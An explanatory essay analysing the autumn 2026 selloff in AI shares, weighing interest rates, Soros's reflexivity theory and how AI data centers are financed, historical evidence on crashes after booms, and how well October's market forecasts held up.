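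By early December, the Federal Reserve had raised its rate only once in 2026. Its *Selected Interest Rates* (2026) lists the rate at which banks lent to each other overnight as 3.89% on December 2, which is inside the range set in September. Several reports on the selloff nevertheless gave the impression of a series of increases. On November 23, for example, Croucher described the Federal Reserve as "still hiking rates."

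Share prices also respond to interest rate increases that investors expect. In late September, traders were betting on at least one more by the end of the year and nearly three more by mid-2027, according to The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026). Two-year Treasury bonds still yielded 4.86% on December 2, almost one percentage point above the Federal Reserve's rate.

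Long-term yields had risen further. The ten-year yield climbed in late September as talks between the United States and Iran faltered (Ruberry, 2026, *Bond selloff deepens on oil fears*), and reached 5.25% on September 29. The 30-year yield passed 5.61% that day, its highest since 2002. Yields rose partly because of fears about oil, but also because investors worried about government debt, the economy was growing strongly, and companies were selling large amounts of bonds, partly to pay for AI.

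Ma's description of bond yields as the highest in more than 20 years is right for 30-year bonds but less clearly right for ten-year bonds, which had yielded about as much in 2007. Ehsan (2026), in *The 10-Year Yield Just Broke Its 2007 Peak*, reported that the ten-year yield had just gone above that level on October 1. It had fallen back to 4.86% by early November. Yields were still unusually high on December 2, at 5.07% for ten-year bonds and 5.42% for 30-year bonds, according to the Federal Reserve.

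| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest yearly inflation | 9.1% (June) | 3.7% (September figure) |
| Federal Reserve's increases | 4.25 points | 0.25 points by early December |
| Ten-year yield | from 1.5% to 3.9% | from about 4.2% to 5.1% |
| Ten-year yield after expected inflation | from −1.0% to 1.6% | from about 1.9% to 2.9% |
| Nasdaq Composite, from record to low | −36% in 13 months | −18% in six weeks (to November 20) |

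Treasury bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices show the yield after expected inflation. On December 2 the ten-year ones yielded 2.91%, 2.16 points less than ordinary ten-year bonds, so investors seem to have expected inflation to average only about 2.2% over the next decade, despite the war. Nearly all of the year's rise in yields was in the return after inflation, which companies can't offset by raising prices.

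A one-point rise in interest rates, as in the formula's example, would take 20% off the value of a company growing at 4%. But the S&P 500 was up for the year in late October, because expected earnings had risen more than enough to offset a lower forward P/E. Higher rates may well explain the lower P/E. In 2022, however, a lower P/E meant lower share prices because earnings forecasts had barely grown.

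### Who blamed interest rates?

The comparison with 2022 seems to have had fewer prominent supporters than those with 1929, 2000 and 2008. Many people blamed interest rates for the selloff without mentioning 2022. CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026) attributed the fall of October 15 to fears that rising rates would hurt AI investment. Croucher reported that the technology analyst Dan Ives counted the Federal Reserve's stance, the election and the turmoil at Nvidia among the causes of a "perfect storm" in November.

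*The Fed's rate hikes helped trigger the dot-com crash* (Mark, 2026) compares the rate increases with those before the crash of 2000, rather than those of 2022. The Federal Reserve raised its rate six times in 1999 and 2000, from 4.75% to 6.5%. That total increase was seven times as large as the one in 2026, but the comparison makes sense for anyone who thinks AI shares were in a bubble.

### In 2026 higher rates also raised the cost of building

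In 2022 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together took in roughly $280 billion of cash from their businesses and had capital spending of about $150 billion. Amazon spent more than it took in, but the group could pay for its investment without outside money. Many smaller technology companies needed outside money, and higher rates hurt them badly, but they accounted for much less of the industry's investment.

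By 2026 most of the US hyperscalers were borrowing to build data centers. Higher rates therefore raised the cost of AI companies' data centers as well as lowering the value of their future profits. Croucher reports that the ECB cited forecasts that the largest US technology companies' capital spending could total about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

The hyperscalers could afford higher rates. An increase of one percentage point adds $1 billion a year to the cost of $100 billion in new debt, and Alphabet alone earned well over $100 billion in 2025. Weaker companies were at greater risk. An analyst quoted in The Wall Street Journal said that the "marginal borrower" in AI, the kind that higher rates could shut out, was anyone except a high-quality hyperscaler. World Socialist Web Site's *Interest rise starts to hit AI boom* (2026), which relayed the remark, also reported that the IPO of Firmus, an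 Australian neocloud, had collapsed the week before CoreWeave's worst falls.

Dan Greenhaus thought rates might already be high enough to stop the riskiest projects. "I don't know whether this is the breaking point," he told CNBC on October 16, according to Ma. He said it might come after rates rose another quarter or half point.

Such a small rise would not ruin a data center by itself. Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in equal yearly amounts over five years. At 9% interest it pays $257 million a year, and at 9.5% it pays $260 million. At 15% it pays $298 million. If the chips earn $280 million a year after running costs, the company can still cover its payments at 9.5%, but at 15% it falls $18 million short each year.

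Greenhaus's remark makes more sense if it is about lenders. A risky borrower pays the government's rate plus a charge for the chance of default, and that charge can rise by several percentage points in a few weeks, as it did for CoreWeave. A further half-point rise in government bond yields could be a breaking point if it made lenders doubt that neoclouds could refinance their debts.

### How government bonds behaved

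Bond prices help to show why shares are falling, because different kinds of news affect the two differently.

| News | Shares | Government bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Higher inflation, so rates will rise | Usually fall | Fall |
| Weaker profits or a risk of defaults | Fall | Usually rise |
| Faster economic growth | Often rise | Usually fall |

In the two decades before 2022, bonds had usually cushioned falls in share prices, but in 2022 rising interest rates pushed both down. US government bonds lost about 12.5% after counting interest, and an investor with 60% in the S&P 500 and 40% in these bonds lost about 16%.

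The rise in yields in September 2026 looked more like a response to news of faster growth than a repeat of 2022. Bond prices fell sharply, yet the Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on September 22. Investors had tolerated higher yields because the economy and profits were strong, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Global bond selloff deepens, as U.S. 30-year yields hit highest since 2004* (2026). US government bonds had lost only 2.6% for the year by September 29.

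The October 14 inflation report initially pushed yields up, as in 2022. But bond prices then recovered while AI shares were falling, apparently because investors were looking for safety. Worry about AI companies' ability to pay their debts explains this pattern better than rising rates do, although the inflation report may have started the selling.

September's jump in yields hurt homebuilders and other companies that are sensitive to interest rates. If rising rates had also been the main cause of October's losses, stocks well beyond AI should have fallen too, but the average S&P 500 stock rose that month.

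This doesn't rule out interest rates as a cause of the selloff. A company can survive months of high rates and then fail when it has to refinance, so the damage may not appear on the days when yields rise. Yields also react to the selloff itself, and Soros's theory of reflexivity can help explain this feedback.

The comparison with 2022 was even weaker in November. Shares fell on November 5 after votes against data centers (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Those votes would have hurt the industry at any interest rate. After the worst week, bond traders began to doubt that the Federal Reserve would keep raising rates (Ehsan, 2026, *This Stock Market Selloff Could Block the Fed’s Rate Hikes*). In 2022, by contrast, the Fed kept raising rates while shares fell.

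Government bonds therefore protected investors better than in 2022, but not reliably. The ten-year yield rose from 4.93% to 5.07% between November 30 and December 2, enough to lower the bonds' price by about 1% just before AI shares fell again.

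## What does Soros's theory of reflexivity explain?

Reflexivity helps explain why a fall in AI share prices was more dangerous in 2026 than earlier in the boom. AI companies had come to depend on investors' money to build data centers, so falling share prices could slow construction and reduce the profits those prices were meant to reflect. By early December the selloff had disrupted some companies' fundraising, but there was little sign that the largest ones were building less.

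### Soros's theory

Before he became a hedge-fund manager, Soros studied at the London School of Economics, where the philosopher Karl Popper was his tutor. He set out reflexivity in his first book, *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), and restated it in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014), a paper in the *Journal of Economic Methodology*.

The theory holds that people's understanding of a complicated situation is always partly wrong, and that they change the situation by acting on that understanding. For example, if enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank may fail even if it was sound beforehand. Beliefs about whether it is raining, by contrast, have no effect on the weather.

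Soros argues that thinking serves two purposes, which can interfere with each other. People try to understand the world (the "cognitive function") and to change it to their advantage (the "manipulative function"). An investor who wants to know what a neocloud is worth, for example, has to estimate its future profits. But investors' opinions help determine those profits, because the profits depend on how much the company can borrow, and lenders pay attention to what investors think it is worth.

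Soros's theory of reflexivity contradicts the efficient market hypothesis, under which prices reflect the available information and stray from a company's true value only at random. Soros thinks prices can also change a company's future earnings, mainly through borrowing and share sales. A company with overpriced shares can sell some, spend the money on growth and earn more than it otherwise would have.

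Many such loops correct themselves, which Soros calls negative feedback. For example, high oil prices lead companies to drill more wells, and the extra oil brings the price down. In positive feedback, a rise in prices produces results that seem to justify a further rise. Eventually expectations move so far from reality that investors notice, and the trend reverses. The fall then reinforces itself in the same way.

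### The conglomerates of the 1960s

Soros's original example is the conglomerate boom of the late 1960s, when some companies bought a series of unrelated businesses, often with their own shares. Investors judged these companies by how fast their earnings per share grew, and a high share price could itself produce that growth.

Suppose a conglomerate earns $1 million a year, or $1 on each of its 1 million shares. Investors pay 30 times earnings, or $30 a share. The conglomerate buys a company that also earns $1 million but costs ten times earnings, or $10 million, and pays with 333,333 new shares. It now earns $2 million on 1.33 million shares, or $1.50 a share. Earnings per share have risen 50%, although neither business has improved. If investors mistake this for real growth and still pay 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $45, and the conglomerate can pay for its next purchase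 with fewer shares.

To grow by another 50%, the acquirer has to buy a company that earns $2 million, then one that earns $4 million. After ten such deals, it needs a target more than 1,000 times as large as the first. The growth also stops if investors lose faith. If they valued the acquirer at only ten times earnings, its shares would fall from $45 to $15, and buying another company at ten times earnings would not raise earnings per share.

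Soros retold the story in a 2009 lecture, roughly transcribed in *Soros Lecture On Reflexivity and Its Application To Markets* (Wolinsky). He said the turning point came when Leasco, a computer-leasing company, failed to take over Manufacturers Hanover, a large bank. (Leasco's target, in 1969, was actually Chemical Bank.) Share prices fell, hidden problems came to light and earnings collapsed. The president of Ogden, one of the conglomerates, told Soros that he had "no audience to play to."

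Soros used this case as the model for an eight-stage sequence of boom and bust, according to Skidelsky (2001), in *The World on a String*. The stages in the 2014 paper are roughly these:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Start | Earnings begin to rise, but investors haven't noticed |
| 2. Acceleration | Investors notice, and their expectations strengthen the trend |
| 3. Test | Earnings or expectations weaken for a while |
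| 4. Conviction | The trend survives, and later setbacks no longer worry investors |
| 5. Widening gap | Expectations move far ahead of reality |
| 6. Twilight | Many investors stop believing in the boom but keep taking part |
| 7. Crash | The trend turns, and forced selling speeds up the fall |
| 8. Partial recovery | Earnings stabilize and prices regain some of their losses |

In Soros's account, every bubble has a real trend and a misconception about it. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that the value of a building doesn't depend on how much banks are willing to lend. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to think that demand for computing power doesn't depend on how much money investors are willing to provide. Some of that demand came from unprofitable AI companies that were spending investors' money.

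### Why earlier falls had a floor

James van Geelen, founder of the research firm Citrini, applied the idea to AI in an October interview with the podcast Monetary Matters. According to Wallstreetcn, he argued that pessimism could push AI shares down only so far during the first three years of the boom, because hyperscalers were paying for most of the building with cash from their own businesses. When investors panicked about tariffs or the Japanese yen, the hyperscalers kept ordering chips, so chipmakers' profits kept growing and their shares recovered.

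Van Geelen said that by 2026 almost every additional dollar spent on AI came from selling shares or borrowing. Investors could change their minds and stop funding new data centers even while AI use kept growing. He thought disappointing revenue was the most likely reason they would do so, according to Wallstreetcn's *“芯片网红”Citrini：AI狂潮靠借钱，市场一慌就可能断粮*. Wallstreetcn attributes the word "reflexivity" to him, but it doesn't appear in the remarks quoted from the podcast.

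Companies' accounts support much of this argument. In 2022 four of the largest technology companies had almost twice as much cash coming in from their businesses as they spent on buildings and equipment. Wallstreetcn's more recent figures look very different:

| Company | Period | Cash from operations | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Year to May 2026 | $32.0 billion | $55.7 billion |
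| Amazon | Year to March 2026 | $148.5 billion | about $147 billion |
| Microsoft | Last quarter of 2025 | $35.8 billion | $37.5 billion, including leases |

Oracle's capital spending rose from 47% of its operating cash flow in its 2022 financial year to 174% in 2026. It planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion from lenders and shareholders. Amazon had only $1.2 billion of free cash flow, although its cash from operations had grown 30%. Microsoft was in a better position than it appears in the table, because it pays for leased equipment over several years.

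These figures date from months before the selloff. More recently, the European Central Bank found that most US hyperscalers had negative free cash flow, though it also said their earnings had broadly met expectations so far, Croucher reported.

Reuters used analysts' forecasts collected by LSEG to estimate that, by 2027, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would together add about $1.57 of capital spending for each extra dollar of operating cash flow. Their free cash flow would therefore fall by about 57 cents for each extra dollar. For example, a company with $100 of operating cash flow and $70 of capital spending has $30 left. If its operating cash flow rose by $50, its capital spending would rise by $78.50, leaving it with $1.50.

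The same estimate suggests that van Geelen exaggerated. If the companies put all their extra cash into data centers, it would cover about 64% of the extra spending (1 ÷ 1.57), so only about a third would have to come from savings, lenders or shareholders. His claim fits the neoclouds much better.

Another widely quoted figure is more misleading. The analyst Amin Mrini calculated that five companies planned to spend 3.8 times their combined free cash flow in 2026, which he described as spending almost $4 for each $1 they produced. But free cash flow is the cash left after capital spending. A company that takes in $100 and spends $79 on data centers has $21 left, so its ratio is also about 3.8, even though it hasn't borrowed anything.

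### What happens when lenders pull back

Suppose a company spends $100 a year on data centers, $60 from its own cash and $40 from loans. AI shares fall, and nervous lenders halve their loans to $20. The company can now spend only $80. A company that used only its own cash would still spend $100, which is the floor van Geelen described. A company that had borrowed $80 of the $100 could spend only $60.

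The feedback begins the next year, when the company has fewer data centers to rent out than it planned. Suppose each dollar cut from construction reduces the next year's cash by 25 cents, and lenders still offer $1 for every $3 of the company's own money.

| Year | Own cash | Loans | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $60.00 | $40.00 | $100.00 |
| 1 | $60.00 | $20.00 | $80.00 |
| 2 | $55.00 | $18.33 | $73.33 |
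| 3 | $53.33 | $17.78 | $71.11 |
| Eventually | $52.50 | $17.50 | $70.00 |

The loop turns a $20 cut into a $30 cut and then stops. Spending would keep falling to zero only if each dollar cut from building reduced the company's cash the next year by at least 60 cents, or if lenders became more cautious after every cut. The second is more plausible, since lenders often lend less to a shrinking borrower.

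A feedback loop doesn't have to end in a crash. This is easy to miss because Soros uses "reflexivity" for both the ordinary feedback between prices and businesses and the full cycle of boom and bust, as *Reflexivity, Business Cycles, and the New Economy* points out. Evidence that falling prices made it harder for AI companies to raise money is evidence of the loop, but it doesn't show that it was strong enough to cause a crash.

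### Did falling prices stop companies from building?

Falling prices quickly made it harder to raise money. In the week to October 15, three companies paused or withdrew plans to sell shares to the public (Mark, 2026, *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off*). They were AirTrunk, a data-center company owned by the investment firm Blackstone; Firmus, an Nvidia-backed neocloud that had hoped to raise $5 billion; and SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. The AI startup Elice went ahead, and its shares lost more than 30% on their first day, October 20 (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Selloff Pushes Goldman Sachs Risk Measure Below Zero*).

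Bonds that depended on much stronger companies lost value too. Those for Meta's Hyperion data center fell below 91 cents on the dollar, and those for a site leased to Microsoft fell below 87 cents, Mark reported. The general rise in interest rates probably caused some of that loss.

But investors were still funding AI. Share sales by data-center companies were down only 4.6% for the year by mid-October, and in November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 16 times what Firmus had wanted. Investors had become choosier, which mainly hurt the companies that most needed their money. The Bloomberg strategist Michael Ball expected the next stage of the boom to favor companies that could keep investing without raising more money from the markets, according to *AI抛售潮引爆增长恐慌，美联储加息预期推迟至明年1月* (许).

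Companies that reduced their building are harder to find. The clearest case is Tesla, which in October cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion. But Tesla also spends heavily on car factories, and the cut is not attributed to trouble raising money. The $5 billion was less than 1% of what the five biggest spenders planned for the year.

Meta did the opposite and raised the bottom of its spending range for 2026 to $135 billion. To land within the range, it had to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter. It must have spent about $86 billion in the first nine months, or $29 billion a quarter, so it would have to build roughly twice as fast. Investors doubted that it could. If Meta fell short, its spending for the year would be below plan even if it had all the money it needed.

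On October 13, just before the worst of the month's selling, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller said that hyperscalers still planned to invest trillions of dollars over the next three years, according to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times. In an account of the crash published on November 23, Croucher names no hyperscaler that had cut its plans, but reports that Nvidia had promised to be "disciplined and selective" about backing its customers. That could reduce some neoclouds' orders later.

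Six or seven weeks is too short to expect much more. Companies order chips, power and buildings years ahead, and hyperscalers usually announce new spending plans with their results, which are next due in late January. Higher interest rates also take time to hurt borrowers, because they apply only to new loans. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that even at CoreWeave, 96% of existing debt still cost about 7%.

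Competition gave the hyperscalers another reason to keep spending. Cornell Capital Group, an investment firm cited by Wallstreetcn, compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves everyone worse off. A company that invests while its rivals hold back could dominate the market, and one that holds back while its rivals invest could lose its business. Each company therefore invests regardless of what the others do, even if together they build too much. On this view, a hyperscaler won't stop just because its share price falls. It would have to run short of money, and in late 2026 most could still borrow easily.

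### Falling AI shares could also make borrowing cheaper

Rich Privorotsky, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, used the word "reflexivity" in October for a loop that works in the opposite direction. On October 22, the day the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.6%, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.193 percentage points to 4.952%, its largest one-day drop since March 2023. Privorotsky said, according to 许, that the problem hurting shares was helping to solve the problem with interest rates. The argument has four steps:

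1. AI shares fall, and investors expect AI companies to build less.
2. Companies that build less sell fewer bonds.
3. With fewer company bonds for sale, investors buy more government bonds, and yields fall.
4. Lower yields make borrowing cheaper and raise the value of future profits, which supports AI shares.

In Soros's terms this is negative feedback. It depends on AI borrowing being large enough to affect government bonds. *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, an August 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that it was, and Waller also said that the AI buildout was affecting bond yields. But 许 exaggerates in calling hyperscalers' bond sales comparable to the government's. The US government borrows roughly $2 trillion a year, while the five biggest spenders planned about $635 billion in total capital spending for 2026, much of it funded from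 their own cash.

Other news on October 22 could explain the drop in yields just as well. France's government debt was in crisis, and investors who sold French bonds needed somewhere safe to put the money. A drone attack on a Saudi oil field had pushed the oil price above $112 a barrel, and investors seemed to worry more about the effect on growth than about inflation. They had also bought US government bonds on October 20, when AI shares fell, EconoTimes reported. Yields may have fallen because investors wanted safety, and not because of the supply of AI bonds.

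The fall in yields helped weak borrowers very little. A drop of 0.193 percentage points saves a company $1.93 million a year on $1 billion of new debt, while paying 15% interest instead of 7% adds $80 million a year. At about the time yields fell, the cost of insuring data-center debt against default rose to a record. The drop in yields didn't last, and on December 2 the ten-year yield was 5.07%, higher than on October 22, although AI shares had fallen much further.

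Higher borrowing costs for weak companies can act as negative feedback. Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKET CALL*, welcomed the rise in borrowing costs at CoreWeave and Oracle because it would stop risky borrowers from building too much. According to Croucher, Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners similarly argued in November that slower spending would leave hyperscalers with more cash and make the boom last longer. The same rise in borrowing costs could therefore ruin a neocloud while protecting the industry from a glut. Which effect was larger depended on how many of the chipmakers' orders came from companies that could no longer borrow.

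### Does the theory fit any outcome?

In late 2026 the AI boom could have been at any of several stages in Soros's sequence. The selloff was a test that the boom had survived if AI shares went on to new records, or the start of the crash if they fell much further. One could also argue that the boom was in the twilight stage, because the S&P 500 was close to its record even though 60% of investors in a Barclays survey reported in late October saw the financing of AI as a problem (Rijo, 2026, *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays*). Because the theory fits all these outcomes, it gives an investor little help in choosing between them.

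Soros concedes much of this. In the 2009 lecture he said that the order of the stages is predictable but their length and strength are not, and that a government can interrupt the sequence. His record shows how hard it is to judge which stage a market is in. He thought the emerging-market crisis of 1997–98 would end a decades-long credit boom, but the boom lasted another ten years. In 2008 he was right about the direction of markets, but his bets were too large to withstand the markets' swings, and he had to reduce several of them at the wrong time.

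Soros defends his theory by arguing that nobody can be certain about social events, because the future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, and each person has to guess what the others will decide. Popper held that a scientific theory must make predictions that could prove it wrong. Soros accepts that his theory fails this test, but says the efficient market hypothesis fails it too, and that social science needs different standards from physics.

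That is a reasonable excuse for not naming a date, but it is hard to reconcile with Soros's other claim, that reflexivity explains and predicts markets better than mainstream economics does. His main evidence is his success as an investor, which could have come more from skill or luck than from the theory. He also says that his approach worked in public markets but not in private companies.

Many economists were unimpressed by the theory. Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate, criticized Soros's use of basic economic terms. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Solow had a point, but that repeated booms and busts had made the theory harder to dismiss. Economists had also studied such feedback loops. In a 1997 model by Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore, a fall in land prices reduces how much companies can borrow against their land, so they buy less land and its price falls again. The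 model undermines Soros's complaint that economists ignored reflexivity, but it supports his view that prices can damage sound businesses.

Van Geelen's narrower version is easier to test. If funding now determines how much companies build, Oracle and the neoclouds should cut their plans sooner and more deeply than Alphabet, even while customers still want their computing power. If customers are buying less and all of these companies cut together, falling demand is enough to explain the cuts.

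He also described how he expected the boom to turn. Analysts might lower their forecast for AI laboratories' combined annual revenue from $400 billion to $360 billion, and the disappointment would spread through companies whose share prices already assumed the growth. The fall on December 4, after news of OpenAI's disappointing revenue, looked much like this. But bad news about a customer would hurt Nvidia's shares under almost any theory. The fall would be evidence of reflexivity only if lower share prices then made it harder to pay for data centers that customers still wanted.

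## How well do past crashes predict new ones?

Past crashes are a poor guide to when the next one will come. Researchers have found that a very large rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely, and that expensive markets tend to give low returns over the following ten years. But an investor in October 2026 could not have used this research to predict where prices would be in December.

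### Why a list of crashes misleads

People who compared 2026 with 1929, 2000, 2008 or 2022 started from crashes and looked for what came before them. They could usually find a common sign, such as market breadth, which narrowed before all four earlier crashes. But this method suffers from selection bias, because looking only at crashes can't show how often the same sign appears and no crash follows.

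An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose crashes come in 10% of years, and a warning sign appears before 90% of crashes and in 30% of other years. Over 100 years, the count would be:

| | Sign | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No crash | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The sign appears in 36 years, and a crash follows in nine of them, so it raises the chance of a crash from 10% to 25%. Someone who studied only the ten crashes would see the sign before nine of them and could easily think the chance was 90%.

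A second sign that was equally good and unrelated to the first would raise the chance to 50%. But warning signs tend to appear together. High share prices encourage companies to sell shares and investors to borrow, so all three signs may predict a crash little better than one.

### How often do markets double and then halve?

*Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) avoided this bias by counting every boom in more than 40 national stock markets between 1900 and 2014, whether or not a crash followed. Prices doubled within a calendar year 72 times. The market lost at least half its value the next year in only three of those cases: Argentina in 1977, Austria in 1924 and Poland in 1994.

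| Starting point | Halved after one year | Halved after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Any year | about 2% | about 6% |
| Market had doubled in one year | 4% | 15% |
| Market had doubled in three years | 5% | 10% |

A boom roughly doubled the chance of a crash, but a crash remained unlikely. After doubling in three years, the market was about twice as likely to double again within five years as to halve.

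Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, made a similar count for large US companies. The S&P 500 had risen about 81% in the three years before its October 2026 record, so the closest comparison in their data is the 158 gains of at least 75% in three years. Within five years, 29 of these had fully reversed and 30 had been followed by another gain of at least 75%. A full reversal of the S&P 500's gain would have meant a fall of about 45% from the record, to roughly 4,300.

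Those 158 cases come from far fewer separate booms, because the researchers checked every month and so counted one long boom many times. They warn against calculating precise odds from so few. They also write that further booms outnumbered reversals at every size of boom, but their count for markets that had doubled in three years shows ten reversals and seven further doublings within five years.

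### Industries crash more often

The Nobel laureate economist Eugene Fama argues that nobody has found a reliable way to identify bubbles before they burst. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tested this on US industries since 1928. It found 40 booms in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. Of these, 21 were followed by a crash, defined as a fall of at least 40% from a peak within the next two years.

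| Rise in two years, both in total and beyond the market's | Industries that crashed within two years |
|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | 14% |
| At least 50% | 20% |
| At least 100% | 53% |
| At least 150% | 80% |

Outside the United States, about half of 107 such booms ended in a crash.

But Fama was right about average returns. The 40 industries gained 7% on average in the next year and had gained nothing after two years, about the same as the market. Some never crashed, and the 21 that did usually rose further first. Their prices peaked about six months after the boom met the researchers' test, and rose another 30% in that time. Only nine of the 40 booms began to crash within three months.

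These odds are much higher than Goetzmann's, partly because one industry's shares swing more than a whole market's and partly because the two studies define a crash differently. Suppose an index doubles to 100, rises to 130 and then falls 40% to 78. Greenwood and colleagues would count this as a crash, but Goetzmann would not, because the index is only 22% below its level after doubling.

Nvidia had not risen enough by October 2026 to meet this test. Its market value rose from about $3 trillion to almost $6 trillion in the two years to the start of that month, while the S&P 500 gained about 36%. An industry would have had to gain about 136% to qualify. Nvidia's gain was closer to those in the 50% group, in which one industry in five crashed. Some memory-chip makers had risen much faster.

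Greenwood and colleagues also found that booms were more likely to crash when share prices had become more volatile, companies had sold more shares, new companies had done better than old ones, or the rise had sped up. Companies had sold more shares in 2026, but AI shares had no final surge like that of 1999. Fast-growing sales did not help identify the US booms that did not crash, which weakens the common defense of AI shares that Nvidia's sales were really growing.

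Goetzmann and colleagues extended the industry data to 2024 and added records going back to 1871. They agree that crashes are more frequent after booms, but found that so are further booms, because industries that have just soared tend to stay volatile. Greenwood and colleagues found that the chance of another large gain did not rise in the same way, and that a boom made a crash more likely even among industries that had been equally volatile. If volatility fully explains the higher crash risk, a boom is a reason for investors to own fewer shares but not to expect a loss.

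Both teams had few independent cases. Four of the 40 US booms were parts of the dot-com boom, for example.

### What high prices say about the next ten years

A high price-to-earnings ratio can return to normal if earnings catch up or prices fall. Campbell and Shiller (2001), in *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*, used US data from 1871 to 2000 to find out which usually happens. They found that these ratios were poor at predicting the growth of earnings or dividends but useful for predicting changes in share prices, which means the ratios had returned to normal mostly through price changes.

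Even over ten years, such forecasts can be badly wrong. In 1996 Shiller used this research to predict that investors in the S&P 500 would earn nothing after inflation in the decade to January 2006, according to Project Syndicate's *Semi Rational Exuberance*. They earned about 6% a year. The method worked much better from January 2000. CAPE, which compares prices with ten years of earnings, was then 43, and investors lost about 3% a year after inflation over the next decade.

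In December 1996 Shiller also warned Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan that share prices were irrationally high. The S&P 500 then roughly doubled in a little over three years before losing nearly half its value (Advisor Perspectives, *What Market Bubble*, 2026). Even at its low in October 2002, it was slightly above its level on the day of the warning.

A later warning has proved no more accurate so far. Advisor Perspectives' *CAPE Fear* (2018) argued that US shares were expensive at 32 times their average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. By December 2026, the S&P 500 had nearly doubled since then, after inflation.

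The fund company Vanguard found that price-to-earnings ratios explained only about 40% of the variation in long-run returns after inflation. If ten-year returns typically differ from their average by 5 percentage points a year, a forecast that explains 40% of the variation would still typically miss by about 3.9 points (5 × √0.6). A forecast of 1% a year would be consistent with returns from about −3% to 5%.

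The method is almost useless over a few months. Suppose high prices lower the expected return from 6% a year to 1%. The difference is about 0.4 percentage points a month, while the S&P 500 commonly rises or falls by 4% in a month for other reasons.

### The boom's earlier alarms

The AI boom had survived several scares before October 2026.

| Alarm | Size of the fall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 27, 2025 | Nvidia 17%, Nasdaq Composite 3.1%, S&P 500 1.5%, all in one day | S&P 500 at a record after three weeks; Nvidia back to its earlier price in June |
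| Worries about AI spending, late 2025 | S&P 500 5.1%, Nasdaq Composite 7.8%, from their late-October records to November 20 | S&P 500 at a record on December 11; Nasdaq Composite still below its record at the end of January |
| Chip crash, July 2026 | South Korea's main index more than 20% in 48 hours | Index almost unchanged by the end of the week; Samsung still nearly 40% below its June peak in mid-October |
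| Autumn 2026 | S&P 500 11.6%, Nasdaq Composite 18.1%, from their records to November 20 | Not recovered by December 4 |

DeepSeek seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals, so investors doubted that companies would keep buying so many chips. In late 2025, investors worried about the cost of data centers, circular deals and high share prices.

Confidence returned quickly after July 2026. On August 18, the S&P 500 was about 7,715, 4.5% higher than in late June. That day, *Top Analyst Sees the S&P 500 at 10,000* (Ehsan, 2026) described a forecast that the index would reach 10,000 within 18 months. The analyst reportedly couldn't find a reason it wouldn't.

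These were false alarms for the market as a whole, but not for every investor. Samsung's shares had still nearly doubled in 2026 by mid-October, according to Reuters' *S&P 500’s march to 8,000 hinges on ‘very, very strong’ third quarter* (2026), but people who bought in June had lost more than a third of their money. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund had to sell most of its shares before they could recover.

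### How many canaries?

On October 16 the strategist Dan Greenhaus said that investors had repeatedly taken some new weakness as proof that the bull market was ending during the previous three years, but the market had always gone on to new highs. He saw no reason to treat CoreWeave's trouble differently, Ma reported.

His argument is a useful warning against panic, but a run of false alarms doesn't mean the next one will be false. A long boom usually has several scares before the one that ends it, so investors could have made the same argument shortly before the crash of 2000.

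Three false alarms are also weak evidence that alarms are useless. Suppose an investor thinks it equally likely that crashes follow 10% of alarms, no more often than in any other year, or 25%, as in the earlier example. For this investor, the next alarm has a 17.5% chance of being real, and three false alarms lower that chance only to about 15.5%.

The largest AI companies also depended more on outside money in October 2026 than during the earlier scares, so their past recoveries were less useful for predicting the next one.

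### Scoring October's forecasts

The most precise bearish forecast came from Joachim Klement, a strategist at the British investment bank Panmure Liberum. According to *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点* (卞, 2026), he expected the AI bubble to burst in 2027 or 2028 and the S&P 500 to end 2027 at 5,000, about 36% below its level in early October. He argued that hyperscalers had almost no free cash flow left and that borrowing was becoming too expensive for them. A few weeks earlier, he had forecast 8,300 for the same date.

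The technology analyst Dan Ives expected AI shares to start rising again once the panic passed, 鲍 reported on October 20. In the same report, Michael Hartnett of Bank of America said investors might avoid risk over the next few weeks because of interest rates, the midterm elections and volatile AI shares.

The table compares these and other October forecasts with closing prices on December 4.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What had happened | Score |
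|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Dalio, October 7 | AI bubble close to bursting | S&P 500 down 6.7% from the October 6 record | Right direction, no date or price |
| Mike Novogratz, early October | Bubble will grow further | Nasdaq Composite down 12.4% from the October 6 record | Wrong so far, no date |
| Joachim Klement, reported October 8 | S&P 500 at 5,000 by the end of 2027 | 7,297, so it would have to fall another 31% | Not due |
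| Many analysts, October 15 | S&P 500 unlikely to reach 8,000 | No close above 7,819 | Right so far |
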